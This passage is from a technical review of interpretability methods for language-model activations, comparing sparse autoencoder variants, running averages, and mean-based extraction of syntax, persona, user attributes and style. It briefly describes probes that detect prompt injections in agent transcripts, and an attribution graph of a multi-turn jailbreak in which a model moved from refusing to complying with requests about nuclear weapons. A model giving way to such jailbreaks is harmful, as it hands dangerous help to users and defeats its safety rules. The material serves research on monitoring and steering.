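But the TopK SAE also placed the verb much closer to the object than to the subject, with similarities of 0.78 and 0.75. The BatchTopK SAE did too. The averages therefore don't show that SAEs encode the misleading reading, and the case for TFA depends on how stable its numbers are.

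A method that uses no grammatical information could produce the same stability. Suppose the predictable code is the plain average of all earlier tokens, and every token is unrelated to every other. The code for "man" is then the average of "The" and "old", the code for the second "the" is the average of the three words before it, and the code for "boat" is the average of the four before it. Because these averages overlap, the verb's similarity is 0.79 to the object and 0.71 to the subject. The control "The sailors man the boat" gives the same two numbers, because the similarities depend only on the positions of the words.

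Real attention doesn't weight all tokens equally, and the measured gap between 0.85 and 0.47 is much wider than this. Still, the test doesn't distinguish parsing from overlapping contexts. A better test would compare "The old man the boat" with "The old man in the boat". If TFA captures the parse, its code at "boat" in "The sailors man the boat" should be closer to its code in the first sentence than to its code in the second.

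### Relations that exist only in the prompt

In another experiment, the usual meanings of words don't help the model predict the next one. Nine random words, such as "apple" and "car", are assigned to the points of a 3 × 3 grid. A random walk between neighbouring points then produces a 500-token sequence of the words it visits. The training text doesn't describe this grid, but after enough steps a language model starts to predict words from neighbouring points. Park, Lubana and colleagues had already found that the main directions of variation in the activations then reproduce the shape of the grid.

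Lubana and colleagues repeated this analysis on the codes. The predictable code clearly showed the grid, while the SAE codes and the new code showed it only partly. The information must come from the context, so it makes sense that the predictable code contains it. But it doesn't change slowly, because the walk is at a different point after every token. The current word also can't be predicted with certainty, since each point has two to four neighbours. The attention layer can place the current word on the grid only because it can use that word to search the earlier text.

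They also edited the model's activations at the end of a walk, replacing the last token's position in the grid's two-dimensional map with that of another point, and checked whether the model now predicted that other point's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine points when they used the predictable code. No standard SAE allowed such an edit. In an appendix, they report that two of the four points also responded to an edit of the new code, although they credit only the predictable code in the main text.

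This experiment is the most informative because it tests an effect on the model's output and smoothness alone can't explain the result. It succeeded only partly, with five of the nine points failing. A systematic study of interventions during text generation remains to be done.

### Who is speaking in a dialogue

The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. The activations came from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, while the SAEs and TFA had been trained on the base version. In a two-dimensional map, only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and it arranged tokens smoothly from early to late. The path of a single conversation had a tortuosity of about 2 in the predictable code, compared with 25 to 32 in the activations and the other codes.

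It is encouraging that the method still works on a model it wasn't trained on. However, most of these conversations had only one turn per speaker within the 350 tokens. The user's tokens came first and the assistant's later, so a code that tracked only position would also largely separate the two speakers. Conversations with many short turns would separate role from position, because a code that tracked role would switch back and forth between the same two regions.

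### A dense code is hard to name

The new code works much like an ordinary SAE code. Lubana and colleagues used the usual procedure to describe its features and found interpretable ones for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, similar to those in a public set of SAEs. They checked selected examples and did not score the whole dictionary.

The predictable code is much harder to describe. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that about 3,700 of the 16,384 features contributed to TFA's combined code for an average token on Gemma, and only 20 of these came from the sparse part. That is too many to explain an activation by listing them, so the evidence for the predictable code consists of maps, clusters and similarities, while the evidence for an SAE usually starts from individual features.

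The predictable code may have a more compact description than a list of its features. The two codes share a dictionary but mostly use different features, about 2,000 for the predictable code and 8,000 for the new one. Within a text, the predictable codes varied mainly along 20 to 30 directions (their effective rank), compared with about 400 for the new codes. A researcher could try to name those 20 to 30 directions instead of thousands of features. But without sparsity, little determines which axes to choose within that small space, so the rotation problem returns. Lubana and colleagues prefer to study the shape of the path through the space, and argue that features are better understood as low-dimensional curved surfaces than as separate directions.

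The attention layer also adds many parameters because it works on the full list of features. With 16,384 features, it adds about a billion, while a standard SAE of the same width for Gemma has about 75 million. Many of these added parameters may be unnecessary, since reconstruction hardly changed when the researchers reduced the dimensions inside the attention layer.

The usefulness of the split also depends on the layer. All the main results come from the middle of the model. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated the norm. Lubana and colleagues think that late layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need. If so, the independence assumption of standard SAEs might suit late layers better than middle ones. The competition during training may also be the cause, since it had already produced similar failures on Llama.

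### Predictable is not the same as semantic

Bhalla and colleagues associate slow features with meaning and fast ones with syntax. TFA does not, and its garden-path result would contradict that division. If the predictable code links "man" to "the boat", the slow part includes a grammatical relation. The same would apply to the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, where attention could retrieve the plural subject at "are".

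A token can also add meaning that the context didn't predict. For example, the most important event in a story may be one that the reader had no reason to expect. TFA should put much of that information in the new code, so someone who monitored only the predictable code would miss a sudden change in what a speaker wants, at least until later tokens carried it forward.

The split also puts all the lasting causes, such as topic, purpose, tense and accent, in the same dense code, and TFA has no term that would separate them.

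## Learning how long each feature lasts

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives each feature its own decay rate, learned during training. The loss has no term for slowness, so a feature becomes slow only if carrying its past forward helps reconstruct later activations. By contrast, a T-SAE fixes in advance which features should be slow, and TFA puts everything it takes from the context into one dense code.

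### A running average for every feature

The encoder is the same as in a BatchTopK SAE, and gives feature j a strength aⱼ(t) at token t. The feature also has a state hⱼ(t), which is a running average of its strengths, and the decoder reads the states instead of the strengths:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

x̂ₜ = Σⱼ hⱼ(t)fⱼ + c

Here λⱼ is the feature's persistence, a number between 0 and 0.999. It is unrelated to the penalty weight λ in other losses. All states start at zero in each sequence.

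While a feature is inactive, its state is multiplied by λ at every token, so its half-life is log 0.5 / log λ tokens. That is about 7 tokens at λ = 0.9, 69 tokens at λ = 0.99 and 693 tokens at the upper limit of λ. With λ = 0, the feature behaves as in an ordinary SAE.

The factor 1 − λ stops a steadily active feature from growing without limit, but it also delays slow features. Suppose a feature with λ = 0.9 has a strength of 10 at one token and then drops to 0. Its state is 1 at that token, then 0.9, then 0.81. If the strength instead stays at 10, the state takes seven tokens to pass 5, and it takes about seven more to halve once the strength drops to 0. This delay makes reconstruction worse both when the feature starts and when it stops. A high λ therefore helps only if the feature stays active long enough, or has enough gaps that the state can fill, to make up for the delay.

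The sparsity budget covers only the new strengths, about 20 per token. The states are much denser, with about 475 non-zero entries per token on Pythia-160M and 560 on Gemma-2-2B. Most of these are small values left over from earlier activity. If the decoder uses only the 40 largest, the variance explained falls by less than one percentage point on either model.

### Mostly short memories

Luo and colleagues trained Persistent SAEs with 16,384 features on about 500 million tokens, in sequences of 256. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, so a typical feature keeps only about 13% of its state from one token to the next and is almost an ordinary SAE feature. The 95th percentile was about 0.45. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest λ (164 features) "slow" and the half with the lowest λ "fast".

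Even the slow features decay quickly. The published examples have a λ between 0.37 and 0.70 on Pythia, or half-lives of 0.7 to 2 tokens, and between 0.77 and 0.92 on Gemma, or about 3 to 8 tokens. However, about half of the states' total strength on Pythia, and 65% to 70% on Gemma, carries over from the previous token, so the strongest features decay more slowly than the typical one.

These values hardly depend on the training setup. Starting every λ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 led to nearly the same distribution, and lengthening training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. Having separate values does matter. When the whole dictionary had to share one λ, it settled at about 0.04, so training for reconstruction favors almost no slowing when it applies to every feature at once.

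The language model matters more. Median λ rose from 0.125 on Pythia-160M to 0.338 on Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track longer contexts. But every SAE was limited to 20 new feature activations per token. If those 20 capture less of a larger model's activations, features that persist without counting toward the limit become more useful, and that alone could raise λ.

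To check whether λ reflects something in the language model, they sorted the features into fifths by λ and applied their persistence score, which measures how much of a feature's signal remains in later activations. The groups with higher λ kept more of their signal at every distance, so λ ranks features correctly, but it greatly underestimates how long their signals last. A signal with a half-life of 8 tokens falls to 0.4% after 64 tokens, whereas the median score for ordinary SAE features after 64 tokens was about 26% of its value after one token.

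This is probably because the encoder can detect much of the context again in each new activation, so the state only has to supply what the encoder misses. A cosmology feature can therefore have a short half-life and still be active on and off throughout an article about the early universe.

Exponential decay may also be the wrong shape. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial 32-token sentences generated from a tree of hidden variables, each governing a fixed span of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. They compared the activation near the end of a sentence with earlier ones and found that the similarity fell in steps, at the distances where the variables' spans ended. In one layer, the similarity was 13 times smaller at eight tokens back than at seven. No value of λ reproduces a factor that stays constant and then stops, because a high λ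 makes the factor persist after its span ends and a low λ makes it decay too early.

### Reconstruction and readability

The Persistent SAE reconstructs activations about as well as other SAEs. It explained 93% of the variance on Pythia, against 94% for BatchTopK, and both explained 73% on Gemma. However, it used slightly more new activations per token (about 22 instead of 19 or 20), so its reconstruction is at best equal to theirs. In a stricter comparison, where every decoder uses only its 20 largest entries, it explained less variance than BatchTopK, by about one percentage point on Pythia and three on Gemma.

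Fast features were easier to explain than slow ones. Their automated interpretability scores were 0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 on Gemma, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for slow features. Fast features include ones for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." and the word "In" at the start of a sentence, while slow features include ones for muscle cars, Banach spaces and ethnic conflict. The judge received only the new strengths, not the states, so the test may understate how well slow features make sense over a passage.

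A dictionary with learned timescales has a very readable fast half, but it isn't more readable overall. Over the whole dictionary, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85, below BatchTopK's 0.91 and 0.87. If these are plain averages, the features between the fast and slow groups must have scored only about 0.8 on both models.

Relative to how often each kind of word occurs, the faster features also tended to be more active on nouns, and the slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions. This fits poorly with any simple division into slow features for meaning and fast ones for syntax, since a slow feature with a topical description may get much of its input from commas.

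### T-SAEs and TFA on the same terms

Luo and colleagues also retrained T-SAEs with the same dictionary size and number of training tokens, and found no clear difference between the high-level and low-level groups on their persistence score. This is a problem for the claim that the high-level group captures what lasts in the language model. But the score follows the projection of the activations onto a feature's direction, whereas the contrastive term acts on the strengths the encoder produces. A T-SAE's high-level features could therefore have steady strengths even if their directions are no more persistent than those of the low-level features.

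The smoothness figures, which measure the strengths themselves, differ between the two papers on Pythia but match on Gemma. Lower figures mean smoother strengths. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, but the retrained version has 0.18 and 0.11, making the low-level group smoother. On Gemma, both papers report 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group.

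It is hard to see why training would reverse the groups on only one model. The retrained version weights the high-level reconstruction less, as Wang and colleagues did, but that should give the contrastive term more influence and make the high-level group smoother. Swapping the two new Pythia figures would bring them within 0.02 of the original ones, so a labelling error is possible. Until someone repeats the measurement, the Pythia result is weak evidence against T-SAEs.

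A Persistent SAE adds one parameter per feature to an ordinary SAE, or about 16,000 in all, while TFA's attention layer adds about 1.07 billion. TFA still explained less of the variance than the Persistent SAE, at 91% on Pythia and 62% on Gemma.

The Gemma figure is well below the 73% to 79% reported in *Priors in Time*, but the version in that paper was trained on twice as many tokens and evaluated on different texts. A method with a billion extra parameters may need more training. Still, the result shows that the Persistent SAE is the better choice on a limited training budget.

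TFA still has one advantage over a Persistent SAE. Its attention layer can retrieve information selectively from the context, while each feature in a Persistent SAE can only fade at its own fixed rate.

### Tracking the subject of exam questions

To test what the slow states contain, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from five subjects, including astronomy and business ethics, so that the subject changed at known points. They then trained a linear probe to identify the current subject at every token. They scored the probe by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

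The probe did almost as well with features chosen in order of decreasing λ as with features chosen using the subject labels. On Gemma, it scored 0.80 with the slowest 1% of features, compared with 0.83 with the entire dictionary and 0.56 with a random 1%. Starting with a T-SAE's high-level group was also much less effective than choosing by λ for the same number of features.

This test avoids a weakness of the earlier T-SAE experiments, in which a probe might have succeeded by recognising individual questions. The test questions came from documents the probe had not seen in training, so it had to rely on something that different texts on the same subject share. But as in the T-SAE tests, the result doesn't show whether slow features separate the subject from a writer's style or purpose.

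A document's subject seems to be spread over groups of features rather than represented by a single slow feature, even though each feature has its own λ. Luo and colleagues found that features on related topics, such as sports or clinical studies, tend to be active near one another. When a new document continued the subject of the previous one, the features that usually accompany a given feature responded more consistently than the feature itself.

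They also tried the method on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Gemma-2-2B read transcripts of another model's work, and a probe on the slow states could still detect an injection up to 350 tokens later, when the accuracy of probes on other features had fallen towards chance. Because Gemma wasn't the agent, this doesn't show that the agent kept or used the information.

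### What the running average adds

A running average smooths any signal, so we can learn little about the language model from the smoothness of the slow states. On Pythia, the slow states had a smoothness score of 0.05 (lower is smoother), but the new strengths of the same features, before averaging, scored 0.21. On Gemma, the scores were 0.03 and 0.26. Ordinary SAE features score about 0.15, so the "slow" features are jumpier than ordinary ones before averaging, and their smoothness comes entirely from the average.

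Even pure noise would become smooth in this way. If a feature's strength varies at random from token to token, its states at neighbouring tokens still have a correlation of λ. This weakens another of the paper's demonstrations, which used a single text of four sentences on different subjects. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity between slow states was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects. For the new strengths, the difference was 0.03. As in TFA's test on story events, the larger difference could be partly because tokens within a sentence are close together.

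But a probe can't use noise to tell whether a new document is about astronomy. The new strengths must already differ between subjects, at least on average. Averaging makes these differences easier to detect by combining weak subject information already in the model across many tokens. At λ = 0.9, it cuts the standard deviation of random variation to 23% of its original size and leaves a constant difference unchanged, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at single tokens becomes one of 0.44.

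It is unclear whether λ needs to be learned. Luo and colleagues took a trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma and added running averages to its features without changing the encoder. The table gives the variance explained and the AUC for identifying the subject. Brackets show the variance explained after refitting the decoder, where it differs.

| Method | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, all features |
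|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no average | 0.73 | 0.52 (random) | 0.79 |
| Average added, λ = 0.5 | 0.58 (0.66) | 0.60 (random) | 0.85 |
| Average added, λ = 0.9 | 0.25 (0.33) | 0.64 (random) | 0.91 |
| Average added, λ = 0.99 | 0.09 (0.12) | 0.65 (random) | 0.87 |
| Average added, λ learned afterwards | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

With all features available, a plain average at λ = 0.9 identified the subject better than the Persistent SAE did. Averaging ruined the reconstruction, but that matters only if the same values have to be used for both tasks. Someone who wants to monitor the subject of a text could use an ordinary SAE for reconstruction and compute the averages separately.

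The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the subject information in 164 features and identifies them without labels. Learning λ after training the encoder didn't achieve this, which suggests that joint training changes which features form. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the later fitting used only 890,000 tokens and some of the rates may not have settled. A random 1% of features also includes many that are rarely active. A useful test would be to choose the ordinary features by their measured persistence, average them at λ = 0.9, and see how close they come to 0.80.

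Cagnetta and Acevedo found evidence of slow structure without using a running average. They counted how many consecutive tokens each of the 1,000 most active features stayed on in ordinary SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The mean rose from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 at deeper ones. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, which keeps every feature's frequency the same, the mean stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. The extra persistence in deeper layers therefore comes from the order of the activations.

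These runs are still very short, partly because features sometimes turn off for a single token and then come back on. Across the five models in the study, 5% to 11% of a typical feature's runs ended in such a gap, and ignoring these gaps lengthened the average run by 21% to 35%. A running average also fills these gaps, which corrects an encoder error if the property was present all along.

In deep layers, the similarity between two activations from the same text levels off as the distance between them grows, instead of fading to zero as it would for a decaying state. The plateau vanished when Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's mean activation, so it comes from an offset that all the tokens in a text share. A state with λ close to 1 could approximate this offset only after a long delay, whereas the mean over the whole text captures it directly.

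## Isolating a factor by averaging: syntax, turns, persona and style

Taking the mean over a whole text is one case of a more general method, which is to average activations that share a factor. The average keeps what the activations have in common and shrinks whatever varies independently among them. One can average over sentences with the same structure to isolate syntax, or over a reply's tokens to find what characterises the reply. The method does not require sparsity or a decay rate, but the result depends on which activations are averaged.

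### What survives an average

Suppose n activations have the form xᵢ = s + rᵢ, where s is the shared part and rᵢ is the rest. Their mean is

x̄ = s + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

If the rᵢ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the second term has standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging four times as many activations halves it.

For example, suppose each passive sentence has a strength of 1 along a "passive" direction and either +2 or −2, with equal probability, along a topic direction. Along a formality direction, each has +2 if it is formal and −2 if it is informal, and 75% of the passive sentences are formal. The table gives the expected mean and its standard deviation.

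| Direction | One sentence | Mean of 4 | Mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Topic | +2 or −2 | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 0.2 |
| Formality | +2 or −2 | 1 ± 0.87 | 1 ± 0.17 |

Averaging shrinks the topic's contribution, but formality's contribution settles at 1, as strong as that of the passive voice. Averaging more sentences doesn't remove formality, because it varies with the passive voice, which all the sentences share.

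Subtracting the mean of a contrasting group removes whatever is equally common in both groups. Suppose 75% of the active sentences are formal. If 75% of the contrasting sentences are also formal, formality cancels, but if only half are, the difference still contains some formality. How well this method isolates a factor therefore depends on how closely the two groups match in everything else.

### Syntax as a mean, meaning as the remainder

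Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, used this method to find which parts of GPT-2's activations resemble human brain activity. For each sentence of a story, they generated ten others by replacing its words with words of the same part of speech and grammatical role. They treated the mean of the ten sentences' activations as the syntactic part of the original sentence's activation, and the remainder as the semantic part. Both parts helped predict activity across widely distributed brain regions in scans of 345 people listening to stories.

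Averaging ten sentences leaves about 32% (1/√10) of the independent variation. As a check, the team trained linear models on the means. The models could predict parts of speech and the depth of the syntactic tree, but not word frequency or semantic category. This check is easier to pass than it looks because the ten sentences use different words from the original. Even one of them, without averaging, would reveal little about the original's meaning.

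The remainder is a bigger problem, because it contains everything except syntax. Caucheteux and colleagues point out that their definition of semantics includes emotional value and textual style. In terms of the speaker model, the remainder combines topic, intent and personal habits.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, improved on this by giving meaning an average of its own. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and about 2,000 pairs of short English sentences. Their syntactic mean S averages sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Their semantic mean averages translations of one sentence into six languages, which share its meaning but not its words or word order. To remove syntax from a sentence's activation X, they subtracted its projection onto S:

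X′ = X − (X·S / ‖S‖²) S

They removed meaning in the same way, then ran two tests. The first measured whether a linear classifier could identify the part-of-speech sequence, and the second measured whether a search placed the sentence's English paraphrase among the top three candidates. The table gives the best result across layers.

| Removed from the activation | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
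|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Syntactic mean | 10% | 90% |
| Semantic mean | 85% | 66% |
| Syntactic mean of a random sentence | 81% | 85% |
| Semantic mean of a random sentence | 85% | 83% |

This is good evidence because removing the wrong mean did little damage, as the last two rows show. Syntax is also much easier to remove than meaning, and enough meaning remains to find 66% of the paraphrases.

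Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether, when two sentences have neighbouring activations, their paraphrases do too, and ran the same test with partners that share each sentence's syntax. On this measure, removing syntax hurt the representation of meaning, while removing meaning left syntax almost intact. They conclude that syntax is the more independent of the two. But in the paraphrase search, removing syntax improved the result from 85% to 90%, so the asymmetry depends on the measure.

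The two means together account for at most about 40% of the activations' squared length in the middle layers. Each sentence had no more than ten words, and the team didn't test whether the means can steer a model. A good translation also preserves politeness and tone, so the semantic mean probably mixes meaning with style.

### The mean over a turn

One can also average over the tokens of a single text. Der, Kamath and Thompson, who wrote *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did this for each turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. For a turn with the set of tokens T, they compute

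x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

loss = ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

where enc and dec are the encoder and decoder of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Only the input changes. Their SAEs had 32,768 features, with 128 active on average, and used activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Averaging over each turn reduced the collection's 266 million assistant tokens to 1.58 million averages, or about 168 tokens per turn. If the tokens were independent, this would shrink token-level detail to about 8% of its original size, but neighbouring tokens are correlated. For a property whose correlation falls by 10% with each token of distance, averaging 168 tokens has the same effect as averaging about nine independent ones, which leaves 34% of the original size. Averaging over a turn therefore removes detail about single words very well, but sentence-level detail less well.

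Averaging over a turn also weakens anything the model stores in only a few places. A property present at two of 168 tokens keeps 1.2% of its strength in the mean. As Der and colleagues note, earlier work found that the activation at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it, but a turn average gives that token the same weight as any other.

Their nested SAE keeps the token-level detail as well. Its first h features must reconstruct the turn's mean, and the whole dictionary must reconstruct every token:

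loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − dec(enc(xₜ))‖² + α‖x̄ − dec_h(enc_h(x̄))‖²

The subscript h restricts the encoder and decoder to the first h features, which are half of the dictionary in the main version, and α is 1. Unlike the slow features of a T-SAE, these features only have to reconstruct the mean on their own, so training puts less pressure on them to encode syntax.

A third design, the decoupled SAE, trains one SAE on x̄ and another on xₜ − x̄. The table gives each design's squared error as a fraction of the target's squared length, so an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

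| SAE | Error on turn means | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested SAE comes close to the best result in both columns. The per-token SAE's 0.355 looks worse than it should, because turn means are unlike anything in its training data. A fairer comparison would encode each token separately and average the reconstructions, since errors at different tokens partly cancel.

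### What the turn-level features describe

In one held-out reply, the assistant wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, but the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had active features described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The nested SAE also had an active feature for incorrect answers to puzzles. The per-token SAE's active features covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the error.

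This doesn't show that the turn-level features detect errors. The published examples for the first feature are all wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle, so it may simply respond to the puzzle. Replacing 95 with 88 and checking whether the feature switches off would show whether it does. Claude wrote the descriptions after reading such examples, and could have identified the errors itself. Der and colleagues also picked this example by hand for its clear contrast.

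The larger comparison used 2,000 held-out turns. For each turn, Claude wrote a summary with 24 fields, such as topic, tone, persona and intent. A judge, also a Claude model, then read two lists of feature descriptions and chose the one that covered the summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons. It won 79.7% against the best per-token list, which ranked features by their highest strength at any token.

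The ranking reversed when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten candidates using only the feature descriptions. The judge picked correctly 95.0% of the time with the per-token list and 73.9% with the turn-averaged list. A rare word identifies a text well but is a poor guide to its general character, so which list is better depends on the purpose.

The coverage result also depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, the turn-averaged SAE's win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. With a smaller judge, the win rate was 62.7% or 82.7%, depending on whether they supplied the opening. A text-similarity measure that uses no judge also slightly favored the turn-averaged list (0.663 against 0.647 for the better per-token list). The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

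### Tracing an answer through a conversation

Turn-level features also make attribution graphs much smaller. In such a graph, each node is an active feature, and an edge estimates how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer. For a source feature with direction f, the weight of an edge is

W = (1/|T|) Σₜ aₜ(f·gₜ)

Here T is the source turn, aₜ is the source feature's strength at token t, and gₜ is the gradient, which measures how the target feature's average input would respond to a small change in that token's activation. In a turn-averaged SAE, aₜ is the same for the whole turn. The team estimates that the graph for a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens needs about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for a graph with separate nodes for every token.

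They applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Starting from a feature for repetitive text, they traced the strongest edges back to a feature for jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token SAE had no feature for jailbreak prompts, and its graph led to the features "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

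A more systematic test showed no such advantage. The researchers wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose for every question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features produced increases of about the same size.

They also checked the edges 36,000 times by adding source directions to the activations and measuring the effect on the target features. The estimates agreed with the measured effects for all three SAEs, though least well for the turn-averaged one. The turn-averaged SAE's graph is smaller and easier to read, but on two measures it explains the least of the model's computation, while the nested SAE's graph explains the most.

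### The model's own persona

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, combine averaging over tokens with a contrast between two groups. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) sets out the original recipe. For a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with 40 questions. Half of the questions are for extracting the vector. The model under study gives ten answers to each combination of prompt and question, and a judge discards the answers that don't match their prompt. The vector is the difference between the two means:

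v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the mean activation over the tokens of the answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the same mean for the answers that don't. Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so subtracting h̄⁻ from h̄⁺ cancels much of the subject matter.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used a version of this recipe on successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors they extracted after 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished chat model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so projecting either vector onto the other keeps about 9% of its squared length. Quite different directions can therefore produce the same trait, so successful steering does not show that a vector is the model's only direction for that trait.

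The vectors also depend on how researchers bring out the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained "evil" text from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three resulting vectors made the model's text more evil, by an average of 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, but each emphasised different facets of the trait. As with formality in the passive sentences, a mean over cruel characters in stories also contains whatever else those characters have in common.

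To see what a persona contrast contains, Der and colleagues ran their turn-averaged SAE on both groups of answers and ranked its features by how much more active they were in the group meant to show the trait. For sycophancy, the top ten included friendly farewells, motivational messages and flattery. For hallucination, the top feature was for declining to predict uncertain events, which is nearly the opposite of making things up. The "sycophancy" contrast thus appears to combine several manners of speaking, and a contrast can pick up features that don't fit the trait's name.

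Vectors for different traits also overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a similarity of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness also made the model somewhat more careless. The standard procedure also requires a model that will show the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the procedure yields no vector, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can supply the direction.

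The best evidence that a persona has a broad effect on behaviour comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three large models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variance among the resulting vectors. The main direction was very similar in all three models, and the default assistant was close to one end of it.

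The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for the default assistant minus the mean for all the roles. Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to adopt other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. One likely reason is that the roles include bards, ghosts and prophets, whose way of speaking remains in the average. Keeping activations within a normal range along the axis reduced harmful responses.

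### The model's picture of the user

A persona vector describes how the model itself is about to behave. There is weaker evidence that the model also represents the person it is talking to.

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the same conversations. It reached 92% to 98%, and all of the probes' published accuracies fell within its margin of error.

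Garg proposes to judge a probe by the share of the available room that it uses:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well a simple description of the text predicts a user's attributes, and the ceiling is how well the full text could predict them. With a floor of 0.95 and a ceiling of 1, a probe can beat the floor by at most five percentage points, which leaves little room for evidence of anything beyond the words. A language model generated the conversations by playing users with known attributes, under instructions that made those attributes easy to detect. The result therefore doesn't show whether Llama represents its users.

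Testing on a different kind of text leaves more room for a probe to outperform the word-counting classifier. When Garg trained that classifier on conversations from another chatbot, its accuracy on the Llama conversations fell to between 76% and 90%. A probe that stayed near 95% in the same test would be much better evidence. Probes for whether a statement is true have passed a similar test. After training on comparisons of numbers, they classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the word-counting classifier was at chance.

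Newer studies cover more attributes but leave similar doubts. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on hundreds of users' introductions, each followed by the start of a sentence stating the user's attribute. This added text prompts the model to infer the attribute, so the probe may detect something that is absent in an ordinary conversation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) used probes for 13 attributes in three models and found that a compressed "user vector" predicted them nearly as well as the full activation. It also steered the models with differences between class means, such as the mean for one age group minus the mean for another. If the older users in the data also write more formally, that difference contains formality as well as age.

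### One author's style

Much work on style concerns broad categories. For instance, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) builds a vector for a style such as joy by subtracting the mean activation for other styles. An individual's way of writing is harder to isolate because it combines many habits.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) starts from a sample in an author's style. For each aspect of style, a language model paraphrases the sample four times, keeping the content but reversing, say, the tone or the use of figurative language. The method subtracts the paraphrases' mean activation from the sample's to get one direction per aspect. The contrast is well chosen because both sides have the same content, so topic should mostly cancel. The method then merges the directions for tone, perspective,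 structure and figurative language, and steers with the result.

The paraphrases don't always isolate the intended aspect. A judge found that vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites meant to change it, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. The directions for different aspects also shared a large component, which Tran and colleagues call the "authorship backbone". They acknowledge that it could partly reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases. Every direction subtracts machine-written text, so anything typical of machine paraphrases will appear in all of them.

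The steering works to some extent. On Reddit posts, human judges preferred its output to that of TinyStyler, a system trained for this task, in 114 of 185 comparisons that weren't ties (62%). But on an automatic measure of similarity to the target author, it scored 0.665 with Qwen3-4B, barely above the 0.660 of a method that uses a single direction. The main comparisons are between methods, so they don't separate the individual author's style from a casual Reddit style. Steering with the vector of another author from the same forum would show how much each contributes to the effect.

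### Intent

None of these experiments isolates what a speaker is trying to achieve. The 24-field summaries in the turn-averaging study include intent, but the published scores combine all the fields. The feature for jailbreak prompts comes closest, because trying to override a safety rule is a purpose, but it may activate only on the stock phrases in such prompts.

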